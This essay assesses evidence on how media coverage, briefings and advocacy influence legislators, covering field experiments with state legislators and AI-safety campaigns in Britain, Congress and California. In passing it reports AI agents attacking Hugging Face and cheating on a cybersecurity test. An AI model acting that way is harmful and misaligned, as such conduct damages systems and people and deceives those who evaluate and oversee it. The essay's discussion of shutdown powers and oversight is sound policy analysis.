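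Media coverage often leads to parliamentary questions. Vliegenthart, Walgrave and colleagues compared news coverage with activity in parliament over several years in seven European countries, including Britain, and found that parliaments tended to take up issues after the media did. In countries where one party usually governs alone, opposition parties responded most. This makes sense, since a critical story gives the opposition something to use against ministers. An earlier study of Belgium from 1993 to 2000 found that the media influenced parliament more than the government. An MP can ask a question with little effort, but a bill on AI needs a minister's time and a place in the timetable.

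News coverage may also influence legislators through the public. In an experiment published in 2017, King, Schneer and White recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets. A few outlets at a time agreed to run stories on the same subject in a randomly chosen week. Over the following week, people wrote about 13,000 more Twitter posts on the wider policy area, or 63% of a normal day's total. Even small outlets can prompt national discussion if they publish together, but the experiment didn't measure whether the posts reached legislators.

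A much older study did trace a news story's effect on government. Cook and colleagues interviewed people before and after a 1981 NBC television report on fraud in home health care. Both the public and policymakers came to see the problem as more important, but policy changed because the journalists and government staff had been working together, not because of public anger. If AI reporting works the same way, a reporter's conversations with a committee's lawyer may affect policy more than the size of the audience does, and they would be as hard for outsiders to see as a private briefing.

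Van Aelst and Walgrave found that MPs describe the media as a very strong influence on the political agenda, but statistical studies that compare coverage with parliamentary activity find smaller effects. Nobody seems to have run a comparable study of AI risk, where it would be hard to separate the effect of coverage from the effect of the events that caused it.

### One sentence in 2023

Advocates can also write something for reporters to quote. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. The letter got extensive coverage, but much of the argument was about whether a pause was practical, and some of the early signatures were fake.

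On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement that put preventing extinction from AI among the world's priorities, along with threats like pandemics and nuclear war. It included no particular policy proposal, so people who disagreed about pauses and licences could all sign. More than 350 people had signed by the launch, including the scientists and company heads whose names briefers still cite to lawmakers. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told The New York Times that many people in AI had expressed such fears only in private.

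The statement was easy to report because a journalist could list famous signatories in the first paragraph and quote the whole text in the second. The Times wrote that industry leaders said AI posed a "risk of extinction", and the BBC ran a headline that experts had warned AI could lead to extinction. Few people who saw only the headlines would have realised that the statement gives no probability or date, and that someone who thought the chance of extinction was one in a thousand could have signed it.

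The statement was newsworthy without a donor's influence because the head of OpenAI had signed a warning about extinction. A critic of funded journalism could point out that Moskovitz also signed it, that Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety, and that the Times reporter was Kevin Roose, whose show now has a Tarbell grant. But that grant came more than three years later, and Tarbell had only seven fellows even in 2024.

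Within days of the one-sentence statement, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said the government was looking at it "very carefully", and in early June he announced the AI safety summit held that November. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the statement out to the European Parliament. Stanford's AI Index counted 2,175 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 49 countries in 2023, up from 1,247 the year before. Most of that increase would probably have happened without the statement, because ChatGPT had been released only six months earlier. Sunak's response may also have had other causes, since he had met the heads of the main AI companies a few days before the statement appeared.

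The statement remained useful after news coverage ended because briefers such as Orpheus and García Martínez could show it to lawmakers and their staff. In a briefing, a lawmaker can read the sentence itself, which is more modest than the headlines were, and ask what the signatories meant. The list of signatories is becoming dated, however. Sam Altman has since publicly opposed requiring government approval for powerful models, so a briefer who points to his name should be ready to explain the change.

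## What do controlled experiments on legislators show?

A legislator who agrees to spend 45 minutes discussing AI may already be worried about it. If they later sign a statement, the meeting may have changed their mind, or it may only have presented them with a statement they were already willing to sign. Campaign records cannot distinguish between the two because they do not show what the same legislator would have done without the meeting.

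In a field experiment, researchers randomly choose which legislators get a briefing or an email and use the behaviour of the rest to estimate what the chosen legislators would have done without it. If the groups are large enough, they will be much alike in party, interests and even traits nobody measured, so any difference in behaviour too big to be chance must come from the information. The researchers also have to count everyone they tried to reach, including those who ignored the invitation, because counting only those who turned up would mean comparing sympathetic legislators with everyone else.

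### Emails about AI

Only one published field experiment seems to have tested ways of informing legislators about AI, and it took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email the offices of all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. Some offices received expert information with a fact sheet. Others received a story, such as the arrest of Robert Williams, whom facial recognition software had wrongly identified. A control group received background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each kind of email had one version about economic and international competition and another about social and ethical effects, and all of them invited the legislator to a webinar.

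Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control emails and stories raised it by 34%, a gap too small to show that stories work better. Technical facts had no special advantage, even though the subject was technical. Schiff and Schiff also found that the ethical version did as well as the economic one in both parties.

Engagement meant clicking on a link, signing up for the webinar or attending it. An intern can click on a link out of curiosity, and the experiment did not measure whether anyone learned anything or acted on it. The percentages are also relative, and Schiff and Schiff's summaries of the study do not include the absolute rates. If five in every 100 control offices engaged, for example, a 28% increase would raise that to 6.4 in every 100.

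Offices in states that had not yet passed any AI laws were more likely to respond, which should encourage anyone trying to reach legislators new to AI policy. Offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions were also more likely to respond, so the legislators who probably most needed help were less likely to reply. The emails were about competition and ethics rather than loss of control, so the results do not show whether a briefer should mention extinction.

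An average effect can also hide differences between the parties. For *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (2022), Purtle, Nelson and colleagues emailed 6,509 state legislators about childhood trauma and mental health. They randomly varied whether the email included figures for the legislator's own state and estimates of the cost to public services. These additions affected Democrats and Republicans differently. An AI nonprofit that tests an email mainly on one party's offices may therefore learn little about how to write to the other's.

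### Briefings on veterans' bills

The experiment most like a private briefing took place in a southern state in 2015. Adam Zelizer, then a graduate student, offered to work unpaid for the legislature's bipartisan Veterans Caucus. Zelizer briefed 76 members of the lower house, about three-quarters of the chamber (Zelizer 2018, *Legislating while Learning*). Everyone Zelizer approached agreed to meet, so the group was not limited to legislators who already cared about veterans.

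Zelizer randomly picked four of 16 bills to discuss with each legislator. Each bill had a one-page report setting out the problem, the current law, the proposed change and the cost. One bill, for instance, would have stopped a state scholarship from running out early for students who took extra courses as part of their military training. The conversation about all four bills lasted about 15 minutes. Zelizer did not ask for support and said the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills. The legislators did not know that Zelizer would later check the public record of cosponsors, so they had no reason to cosponsor a bill just to please a researcher.

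Zelizer counted each combination of one legislator and one bill as a pair. The 76 legislators and 16 bills made 1,216 pairs, and the briefings covered 304 of them. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they had heard about in a briefing and 8.1% of the others, a difference of 5.4 percentage points. Adjusting for differences between bills and between legislators lowered the estimate to 5.0 points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 8.4.

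*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) reports that briefings increased cosponsorship by 60%, though from a low base. In an interview with Grossmann (2022), *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, Zelizer said that talking to 20 legislators convinced one to cosponsor a bill. This understates the effect per conversation, because each conversation covered four bills, so briefing 20 legislator-bill pairs took only five conversations. The whole round of 76 meetings produced about 16 extra cosponsorships.

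Zelizer doubts that the briefings worked just by alerting legislators to bills they had never heard of. Every member would have heard of the bills that reached a floor debate, yet the effect was about as large for those bills as for bills that did not.

The briefings mostly influenced legislators who were already likely to agree. Zelizer measured likely agreement by how often each legislator had cosponsored other bills from the same sponsor. Briefings roughly doubled cosponsorship among legislators with an average record, from 5.1% to 10.7%, but made almost no difference among those who rarely supported the sponsor's bills.

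A simple model can explain this pattern. Zelizer supposes that a legislator's expected benefit from a bill is −(*m* − *i*)² − *V*, where *i* is the outcome the legislator wants, *m* is the outcome he or she expects from the bill, and *V* measures how uncertain that expectation is. The legislator supports the bill if this benefit is above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is −3 and a briefing reduces *V* from 3 to 1. For a legislator who wants an outcome one unit from the one expected, the benefit rises from −4 to −2, and he or she now supports the bill. For a legislator who wants an outcome three units away, the same briefing raises the benefit from −12 to −10, which is still too low.

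Information could also reduce support. One of the 16 bills had a serious drafting error, which Zelizer pointed out in the briefings. The sponsor later corrected it and asked for cosponsors during the floor debate. By then 78% of the unbriefed legislators had cosponsored the bill. Briefed legislators were 16 points less likely to have done so and 17 points less likely to vote for it. This is only one bill, which Zelizer singled out after the fact, and the gap in cosponsorship could fairly easily be chance. Still, the result suggests that some legislators listened to the details and remembered them.

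### Do briefed legislators influence their colleagues?

If legislators take cues from each other, a briefing for one may also influence others. Zelizer could test this because most legislators shared a suite with one or two colleagues, and their assistants sat together in the front room. The lottery determined which legislators were briefed on a bill, so it also determined which had a briefed officemate.

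Zelizer returned in 2016 with 16 new bills and combined the data from both years. Briefings raised cosponsorship by 4.5 percentage points among those who received them and by 3.5 points among officemates who did not. The second effect is 79% as large as the first. Zelizer (2019) gives this as about 80% in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, but said about 60% in the later interview with Grossmann.

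Neither percentage deserves much confidence. Zelizer (2018), in *Supplementary Materials for “Is Position-Taking Contagious?”*, also analyses the years separately. The estimated effect on officemates was zero in the first year, so all the evidence of influence between officemates comes from the second. In that year, the estimated effect on officemates was larger than the effect on the people who had been in the meeting, which is hard to explain as a real difference. Both numbers are probably imprecise, and cues probably had some effect, though its size is unclear.

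Zelizer delivered the reports between weeks five and eight of a 14-week session. The legislators who received them began to cosponsor more bills in week eight or nine, but their officemates didn't until about week ten or later. Officemates' support rose by 8.6 points for bills that reached the floor and by almost nothing for bills that died in committee. Legislators seem to look to a colleague when they have to take a position, so a briefing on an AI bill that never gets a vote may not influence anyone beyond the person who received it.

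Legislators who received a briefing and also had a briefed officemate were 11.8 points more likely to cosponsor, more than the sum of the two separate effects. Zelizer's *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* concludes that cues from colleagues add to other information instead of replacing it. An advocate with few staff may therefore do well to brief two legislators who talk every day before briefing others.

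In two interview studies published in the 1970s, members of Congress said that cues mattered to between 40% and 75% of their votes, which also suggests that cue-taking is common. But studies before Zelizer's that used random assignment found little sign of it. One looked at members of Congress whose offices a lottery had placed near each other. People probably take advice from friends more than from whoever is next door, and members of Zelizer's legislature largely chose whom to share an office with.

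Fong (2020), in *Expertise, Networks, and Influence in Congress*, tested whether members of Congress take cues from colleagues who have recently become better informed. Most committee seats change hands just after an election, when much else is changing too, so Fong studied members who joined a committee mid-session because somebody had died, resigned or moved. New committee members soon learn more about the committee's subject by attending its hearings and reading its bills. Colleagues who had often cosponsored a new committee member's bills then voted with that member 3.9 more times over the session.

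Four votes is a small share of the hundreds Congress holds in a session, but these colleagues already agreed 73% of the time, which left fewer votes to change. Party leaders choose who fills a vacancy, so Fong's study was not randomized, but its result comes from Congress itself and concerns votes, which matter more than cosponsorship. The result also suggests that advocates should choose carefully whom to brief, because a new member of the committee that handles AI can influence people who would never accept a meeting with a nonprofit.

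Zelizer also tested group discussion. A bipartisan caucus of first-term legislators randomly selected bills to discuss at its meetings. Discussion raised support for the selected bills, especially among members of the party opposite the sponsor's. Legislators were normally less willing to support a bill from the other party, even when its sponsor's voting record was close to their own, and discussion almost removed this reluctance. The result is less certain than the one for private briefings because this experiment randomized bills, which allows fewer comparisons. But private briefings had mainly helped legislators support bills they were already inclined to like, so a group like the one in Schumer's forums may be better at winning over members of the other party.

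### Does it matter who gives the briefing?

Zelizer worked for legislators, unlike the nonprofits that brief them on AI. In 2016, an advocate for a veterans' interest group gave some of the briefings. These raised cosponsorship by 0.7 points, compared with 4.4 points for Zelizer's that year. Both estimates had wide margins of error, so this comparison alone cannot show that the advocate was less persuasive.

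In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) ran four field experiments in two state legislatures in which lobbyists gave legislators policy information. They found no effect on the positions legislators took. The same kind of information did have an effect when it came from a legislative staffer, and the researchers conclude that legislators are cautious about what lobbyists tell them.

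These results are discouraging for groups like ControlAI and the Center for AI Policy, but more encouraging for fellowships, because a fellow on a legislator's staff is in much the same position as Zelizer was. However, the experiments tested whether information from a lobbyist changes positions on bills already before a legislature, not whether an advocate can introduce a subject that a legislator has hardly thought about, or improve a bill's text by working with a sympathetic office. The lobbyists could also have persuaded a few legislators even though the average effect was near zero.

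Advocates may have more success when they tell legislators what their own voters think. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled people in New Mexico about a spending proposal and sent randomly chosen legislators the results for their districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted than colleagues who did not get the results. García Martínez takes opinion polls to meetings for a similar reason, although an MP learns less from a national poll about superintelligence than from a poll of the constituency. Polls like these can also influence legislators without teaching them anything about AI.

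### Research language in bills and posts

In 2019 the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, which matches researchers with legislative offices, tested its method in Congress. *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, by Crowley, Scott and colleagues, reports on the test, which enrolled 96 congressional offices. The control offices received publicly available research summaries, while the other offices got the Collaboration's help with policy on children and families.

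Over the next six months, 23% more of the offices that got this help introduced at least one bill containing research language. They were no more likely than the control offices to introduce bills on children and families, which fits the aim of helping legislators with what they were already doing. The 23% refers to the number of offices, though people sometimes describe the result as a 20% increase in bills that use research. If the two groups were about the same size, the difference is between six and 11 offices, depending on whether 23% is a relative increase or a gap in percentage points.

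A bill counted as using research language if it referred to scientific findings or called for a new study. Crowley and Scott (2023), in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, argue that the quality of the terms matters as well as their presence, and distinguish bills that refer to a particular study design, such as a randomised trial. A sponsor can still quote a good study in support of a bad provision. The trial did not test whether the bills were better or whether more of them became law.

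Staff in the offices that received help also rated research 7% more highly as a way of understanding problems. They did not differ measurably from the control group in how much they valued it for deciding policy directly or for defending a position. Scott and colleagues welcome the finding that the political use of research did not increase. However, these answers came from staff who knew they were in a study about research, whereas the bills are a public record.

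The same team then tried emails, which cost far less than arranging meetings. Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, randomly assigned 3,034 state legislators on health committees to receive up to 75 emails between March 2020 and March 2021, and 1,016 to receive none. Researchers wrote one- or two-page fact sheets on subjects such as masks, drug use and violence during the pandemic. The emails went out in the researchers' names, with an offer to answer questions. Each email led to about two substantial exchanges with legislators or their staff, such as a request to meet or testify.

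A computer then searched the legislators' social media posts about COVID-19 for some 200 phrases associated with research. Legislators who received the emails wrote 24% more posts containing such phrases, or about 789 extra posts. That is roughly one extra post for every four legislators over 16 months. About 70% of the legislators wrote no such posts. If everyone in the group received all 75 emails, more than 280 emails were sent for each extra post.

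Legislators in the trial who received the emails also wrote fewer posts about producing or sharing new research, which nobody seems to have expected. The article's abstract gives the reduction as 31%, but the detailed results show that these legislators wrote 31% as many posts, a reduction of 69%. Scott and colleagues suggest that they may have felt enough research already existed.

Nobody checked whether the posts were accurate, so a post claiming that "the data show" masks are useless would count as research language. Counting how often legislators mentioned the International AI Safety Report would have a similar problem, since a legislator could cite it in favour of a law or quote its uncertainties as a reason to wait. The trial also compared sending fact sheets with sending nothing, so it doesn't show whether a short document works better than a long one.

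### When the outcome is an actual policy

The best experimental evidence that research can change policy comes from mayors, who can often adopt a policy themselves. Jonas Hjort and colleagues published two experiments in 2021 that together covered 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In the first, mayors were willing to pay to learn research results, changed their beliefs after hearing them, and valued large studies more than small ones. In the second, the researchers invited randomly chosen mayors to a short session on evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Informing a mayor made the municipality 10 percentage points more likely to be using such letters over a year later.

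This is a large effect for a single session, and it is an effect on what governments did rather than on what politicians clicked on or wrote. But the policy was unusually easy to adopt, because reminder letters are cheap, bring in money, annoy few people and have good evidence behind them. An MP who leaves a briefing convinced that advanced AI needs binding rules still has to persuade ministers, colleagues and perhaps a party leader, and no study shows that any particular rule would work. The Brazilian result is more relevant to small decisions that one official can make, such as a governor ordering state agencies to report failures in their AI systems.

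### What would 100 briefings achieve?

If 100 legislators were each briefed on one bill, with the same results as in Zelizer's first year, 13 or 14 would cosponsor it. About eight of them would have done so anyway, so the briefings would add about five cosponsors. Campaigns usually count successes in a way that would credit the briefings with all 13 or 14. If each meeting covered four bills, as Zelizer's did, 100 meetings would add about 20 cosponsorships.

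Officemates might add three or four more for every 100 briefings, based on the combined results from both years and assuming each briefed legislator shares a suite with one unbriefed colleague. Based on the first year's results alone, they would add none.

The bill with the drafting error shows how misleading a raw success rate can be. The table gives the number of supporters per 100 legislators briefed.

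| What legislators were asked to judge | Supporters after a briefing | Supporters expected without one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zelizer's 16 bills in 2015 | 13 or 14 | 8 | About 5 more |
| The bill with the drafting error | 62 | 78 | About 16 fewer |
| ControlAI's statement | 48 or 49 | Unknown | Unknown |

A group that gave 100 briefings on the flawed bill could have reported a 62% success rate, well above ControlAI's 48.5%, even though its briefings had reduced support for the bill. ControlAI's briefings probably did not discourage people from signing, but its success rate alone is not enough to rule that out.

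The figure to compare with ControlAI's 48.5% is 13.5%, because both include people who would have given their support anyway. Zelizer's five points exclude those people, so dividing 48.5 by five does not show that ControlAI is ten times better. Even the comparison with 13.5% is imperfect, because all the legislators Zelizer approached agreed to meet, whereas ControlAI met those who answered its emails or came through a colleague's introduction. ControlAI also asked people to sign and could follow up for months, while Zelizer asked for nothing and had only the rest of a 14-week session. Asking may matter a great deal, since most of the unbriefed legislators cosponsored the flawed bill after its sponsor called for support.

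The experiments give some idea of how large an effect to expect. Five extra supporters per 100 briefings is a modest result, and Zelizer had the advantages of popular bills and a trusted position inside the legislature. If ControlAI's briefings caused nearly half of recipients to sign, they were far more persuasive than anything in these studies. That is possible, because signing a short statement may be easier than choosing a bill to cosponsor, and few MPs would have found the statement without ControlAI. But the effect is probably smaller than 48.5 percentage points, because some signers must have needed little persuading.

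### From veterans' bills to AI

Zelizer chose veterans' bills partly because hardly anyone objects to them, as a precaution against the experiment doing harm. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, so few other people were briefing legislators on the bills. Legislators who hear about AI risk from a nonprofit may also hear from companies such as OpenAI, and none of these experiments tested a briefing that had a well-funded rival.

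Zelizer told Grossmann that cue-taking would probably be weaker on contested and prominent issues because legislators already know more about them. By late 2026 AI was prominent and contested, but many legislators still knew little about how the systems work, so a briefing could teach them as much as Zelizer's did, or more. They might not act on what they learned, though, because supporting a licensing law would make enemies, unlike supporting scholarships for trainee soldiers.

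Party loyalty could weaken the effect further. AI policy in America began with bipartisan support, but later events made it doubtful that this would last, so Schiff and colleagues surveyed 129 legislators in 44 states for *How new issues become polarized*. If AI becomes a party issue, Zelizer's results suggest that briefings would mostly help legislators support what their side already favours. A campaign could then gain supporters while the parties moved further apart.

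Zelizer's reports reduced uncertainty because someone who reads one page about a scholarship bill knows fairly well what it will do, but an honest briefing on advanced AI may increase it. A legislator who associated AI with chatbots and recipes learns that some experts fear extinction, others think it very unlikely, and nobody has a reliable test to settle the question. In the model of uncertainty, legislators are less likely to support a bill when they are less sure of its effects. A briefer can partly avoid this problem by asking for something whose effects are easy to predict, such as incident reports. Uncertainty about the danger itself could also make a cautious legislator more willing to act, but the model does not cover that, because it treats the problem as given and only the bill's effects as unknown.

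The main result also may not hold in other settings. Zelizer's legislature was part-time and gave its members little staff support. Members of Congress have aides to check what a visitor says, and British MPs usually vote as their party tells them to. The effect may have varied even within Zelizer's legislature. Among the few legislators who had offices to themselves, the estimated effect of a briefing was only 1.1 points, with a large margin of error.

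Nobody seems to have run an experiment with legislators on AI since 2021 that measured more than clicks and webinar attendance. A briefing campaign could run one cheaply because it cannot meet every legislator at once anyway. Suppose ControlAI starts work in a new country and lists 400 legislators it has never contacted. It invites 200 of them, chosen at random, and leaves the others until the following year. If 30 of the invited legislators and ten of the others have signed by then, the invitations produced about 20 signatures, however many meetings they led to. Supporters might recruit colleagues from the second group, which would make the campaign look less effective than it was. ControlAI could reduce that problem by asking new supporters to wait a year before introducing anyone from the second group, but it would then go without the kind of introductions that helped it grow in Britain.

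## Did the briefings or outside events move lawmakers to act?

Researchers can run an experiment comparing legislators who received a briefing with others who did not, but they cannot observe whether a law would have passed without the advocates. By the time a parliament acts, hundreds of people have written to ministers, testified or drafted clauses, and several of them will claim that the law was their idea. Outsiders can at least check those claims against the record.

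### Four kinds of evidence

Timing is the easiest evidence to check. If a proposal existed before an accident, the accident did not inspire it. The timing proves little else, though, because advocates make proposals all the time, and some will happen to predate any given event.

Matching text is stronger evidence of influence. In 2019 reporters at USA Today and The Arizona Republic used software to compare state bills and found at least 10,000 from the previous eight years that legislators had copied almost entirely from model legislation, which companies and campaign groups write for them. More than 2,100 of these bills became law. A match shows who wrote the words, but not why other legislators voted for them. A group can also change a law without adding any words to it, for example by persuading the sponsor to drop a clause.

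Legislators can also say what moved them to act. They know their own motives best, but they thank people out of politeness and seldom admit that a lobbyist changed their mind. An account is more convincing if it credits somebody the legislator has no reason to flatter.

The best test is to compare legislatures that received briefings with ones that didn't. If both reacted to the same event in the same way, the briefings were probably unnecessary. But briefers tend to go where they expect legislators to be interested, so the legislatures they skip may have been less interested from the start.

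### Two debates and a shutdown clause

lgonza writes that ControlAI "spearheaded" two House of Lords debates in January 2026. Lord Fairfax opened the first, on 8 January, with ControlAI's help. He asked ministers to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban. ControlAI's draft law that September contained the second and third of these. But Fairfax also told peers that he had first spoken about the danger in his 20s and had raised it again two years before this debate, according to Hansard. ControlAI had not yet briefed anyone in Parliament then. It probably gave Fairfax better material and a clearer request, and deserves less credit for the debate itself.

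The second debate, on 29 January, was about Lord Hunt's call for an international moratorium. Neither debate changed government policy. Lord Leong, replying to Fairfax, defended regulating most AI "at the point of use" and doubted that a single AI bill could cover everything.

Lord Goldsmith asked in the first debate whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power plants do. Ten weeks later, on 18 March, Alex Sobel proposed much the same thing in new clause 12 (NC12), an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Its 11 co-sponsors came from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* confirms that the group worked with Sobel on the amendment.

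Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) has the full text of NC12, which would have let the government give a minister power to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, during a cyber emergency that posed a "catastrophic risk". Such a risk meant a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills.

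Sobel told MPs on 2 June that the power would cover AI cyber-attacks and the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres, as Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026) records. The drafting looks narrower, because it applied to systems already available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. The power might not have applied to a dangerous system being trained in a British data centre until the company released it.

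MPs never voted on NC12. The Commons debated the bill on 16 June and voted on three other amendments, all of which failed, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The bill went to the Lords without NC12.

### The government's own clause

Ministers had been unwilling to single out AI in the bill. In February a Conservative frontbencher, Ben Spencer, proposed that companies reporting a cyber incident say whether it involved a new kind of failure in a machine-learning system. He withdrew the amendment after the government called the bill "technology-agnostic", according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026).

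By 4 September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). On 19 October they tabled their own AI amendment, intended to help the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). A critical article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), describes much broader powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that refuse to cooperate. The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November. Four days later *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (Business Quarter, 2026) still described it as proposed legislation.

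The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July is an obvious explanation for this change of mind. Britain also had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had appointed an AI minister to attend cabinet, so the policy might have changed anyway. Briefings may have contributed through Parliament. In early September, peers called for emergency powers such as an AI "kill switch", according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026), and some of the pressure on ministers may have come from people ControlAI had briefed. ControlAI is less likely to have influenced ministers directly. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

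The text doesn't support ControlAI's claim much either. According to published descriptions, the government's clause covers inspection, testing and learning from incidents, which is closer to Spencer's rejected amendment than to an emergency shutdown. There is some overlap with NC12, which included regular reports on the causes of AI emergencies. If ministers took anything from the campaign, it was probably the idea that this bill could deal with AI.

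They were also lucky with the timetable. The bill had not passed when the parliamentary session ended in April, and the government carried it over to the next one, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026). If it had passed in the spring, ministers would have needed another bill for their clause in October.

### A bill that ControlAI wrote

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. ControlAI wrote it with help from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill would ban the development of superintelligence in Britain, restrict the technologies that lead to it and require the government to seek an international ban. Offenders could face large fines or prison.

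Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes the bill's main test, which is whether a system could seriously damage national security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities. The test describes what a system could do to a government, whereas most definitions of superintelligence compare AI with human intelligence. A court would still have to decide what an unfinished system was capable of.

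The bill is very unlikely to become law because it is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual legislator instead of a minister. The government controls most of the Commons timetable, leaving these bills a few Fridays a year, and opponents can often defeat one by talking until the time runs out. A private member's bill also dies if it hasn't passed by the end of the session, because only government bills can be carried over. For example, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) had its formal first reading in the Lords in March 2025 and got no further before the session ended 13 months later.

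The government had refused to support Sobel's bill by the day it appeared, but left room for narrower national security measures, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). There is no sign that the bill had progressed further by early December. Members often introduce such bills for publicity, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes. Sobel seems to have had a similar aim, writing in PoliticsHome that the bill would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep".

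### Congress after the Anthropic resignation

On the day Sobel introduced the bill in London, Jacob Coxon warned on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it may kill everyone before the decade is out. Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic after four months and given up his equity. Several Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. By that Friday, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action, according to Solender. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI.

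The attack on Hugging Face seven weeks earlier had not caused a comparable rush. Luciana Berger, the peer who leads ControlAI's British campaign, told Ahmed at the time that she had to scroll a long way through the news to find it. Congress also spends most of August away from Washington, and a researcher who gives up a fortune to warn people is a simpler story than agents cheating on a cybersecurity test.

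There is direct evidence about the motive for one Senate bill. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was negotiating a safety bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and John Thune. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people familiar with the talks said Coxon's resignation was the main reason for the bill. These people were anonymous and may have wanted the bill to sound urgent, but they had no obvious reason to credit Coxon over a lobby group.

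Others besides Coxon were trying to influence Congress that week. The day after his post, OpenAI emailed a number of offices, urging them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation". A member who called for action that Thursday may have heard from Coxon, OpenAI, worried constituents and a nonprofit within two days.

Many of the members with a specific plan had also been interested in AI for some time.

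| Response in September 2026 | Earlier record |
|---|---|
| Ted Lieu promoted a bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, requiring AI systems to have a "kill switch" | Lieu signed the 2023 extinction statement, and the two introduced their bill in July |
| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune negotiated a safety bill | Klobuchar and Thune had sponsored a bipartisan AI bill in 2023 |
| Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced a ban on superintelligence and a federal agency for advanced AI | Sanders had backed a pause in August |
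| Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack | Hawley had proposed licensing advanced AI in 2023 |
| Lieu and Bill Foster led a push for a House select committee on AI | Foster had attended AI safety events |

Lawmakers' earlier interest in AI may not have come from a briefing. Lieu has a degree in computer science and Foster is a physicist. ControlAI had met few members of Congress by May, though it had briefed many of their staff. Pinsent Masons reports that ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on bans like Sobel's, so it could plausibly have influenced the Sanders-Casar bill. Comparing the texts of the two bills would be a good way to check.

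None of these proposals seems to have become law by early December. In September the House had only four working days left before the election, and the Speaker, Mike Johnson, planned to use some of them for a narrow bill on data centres. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, report that Johnson spoke of a "partnership" with AI companies. They also found that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the Senate talks, while AI safety groups feared the result would let the industry police itself. The bill most likely to result from the concern about AI was therefore one that many of the people who had been warning Congress did not trust.

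The select committee may have better prospects, because Democrats take control of Congress in January and could set one up in the House without the president's agreement. Some members object that it would take work away from their own committees. Later in the autumn the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argued in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* for one covering both chambers. The anonymous senior Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong still liked the idea of a select committee, because it could learn about AI and "do that work for me". This is another example of cue-taking, and if the committee is created, advocates would have far fewer people to brief.

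### Who wrote California's law?

SB 53 is a better case for tracing influence, because it became law and much of its history is public. In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means they help write it and then organise support for it. Three nonprofits sponsored SB 53: Encode AI, the Secure AI Project and an affiliate of the Economic Security Project. Encode and the Economic Security Project had also sponsored SB 1047, along with the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

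The academics became involved through Governor Newsom, who announced after the veto that he would work with Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The expert group they led reported in June 2025 and recommended, among other things, more transparency from developers, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

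Senator Scott Wiener set out SB 53 that February, before the experts had published anything, and it covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On 9 July, three weeks after their final report, Wiener added requirements to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Judging only by the timing, the experts appear responsible for these additions, and Wiener's office credited them.

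But SB 1047 already contained safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the computing cluster. Newsom vetoed that bill before he asked the experts for advice, so these ideas can't have originated with them. SB 53 left out the most disputed parts of SB 1047, such as the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. Wiener and the nonprofits probably supplied most of the content, and the academics helped make the smaller version acceptable to Newsom. He signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

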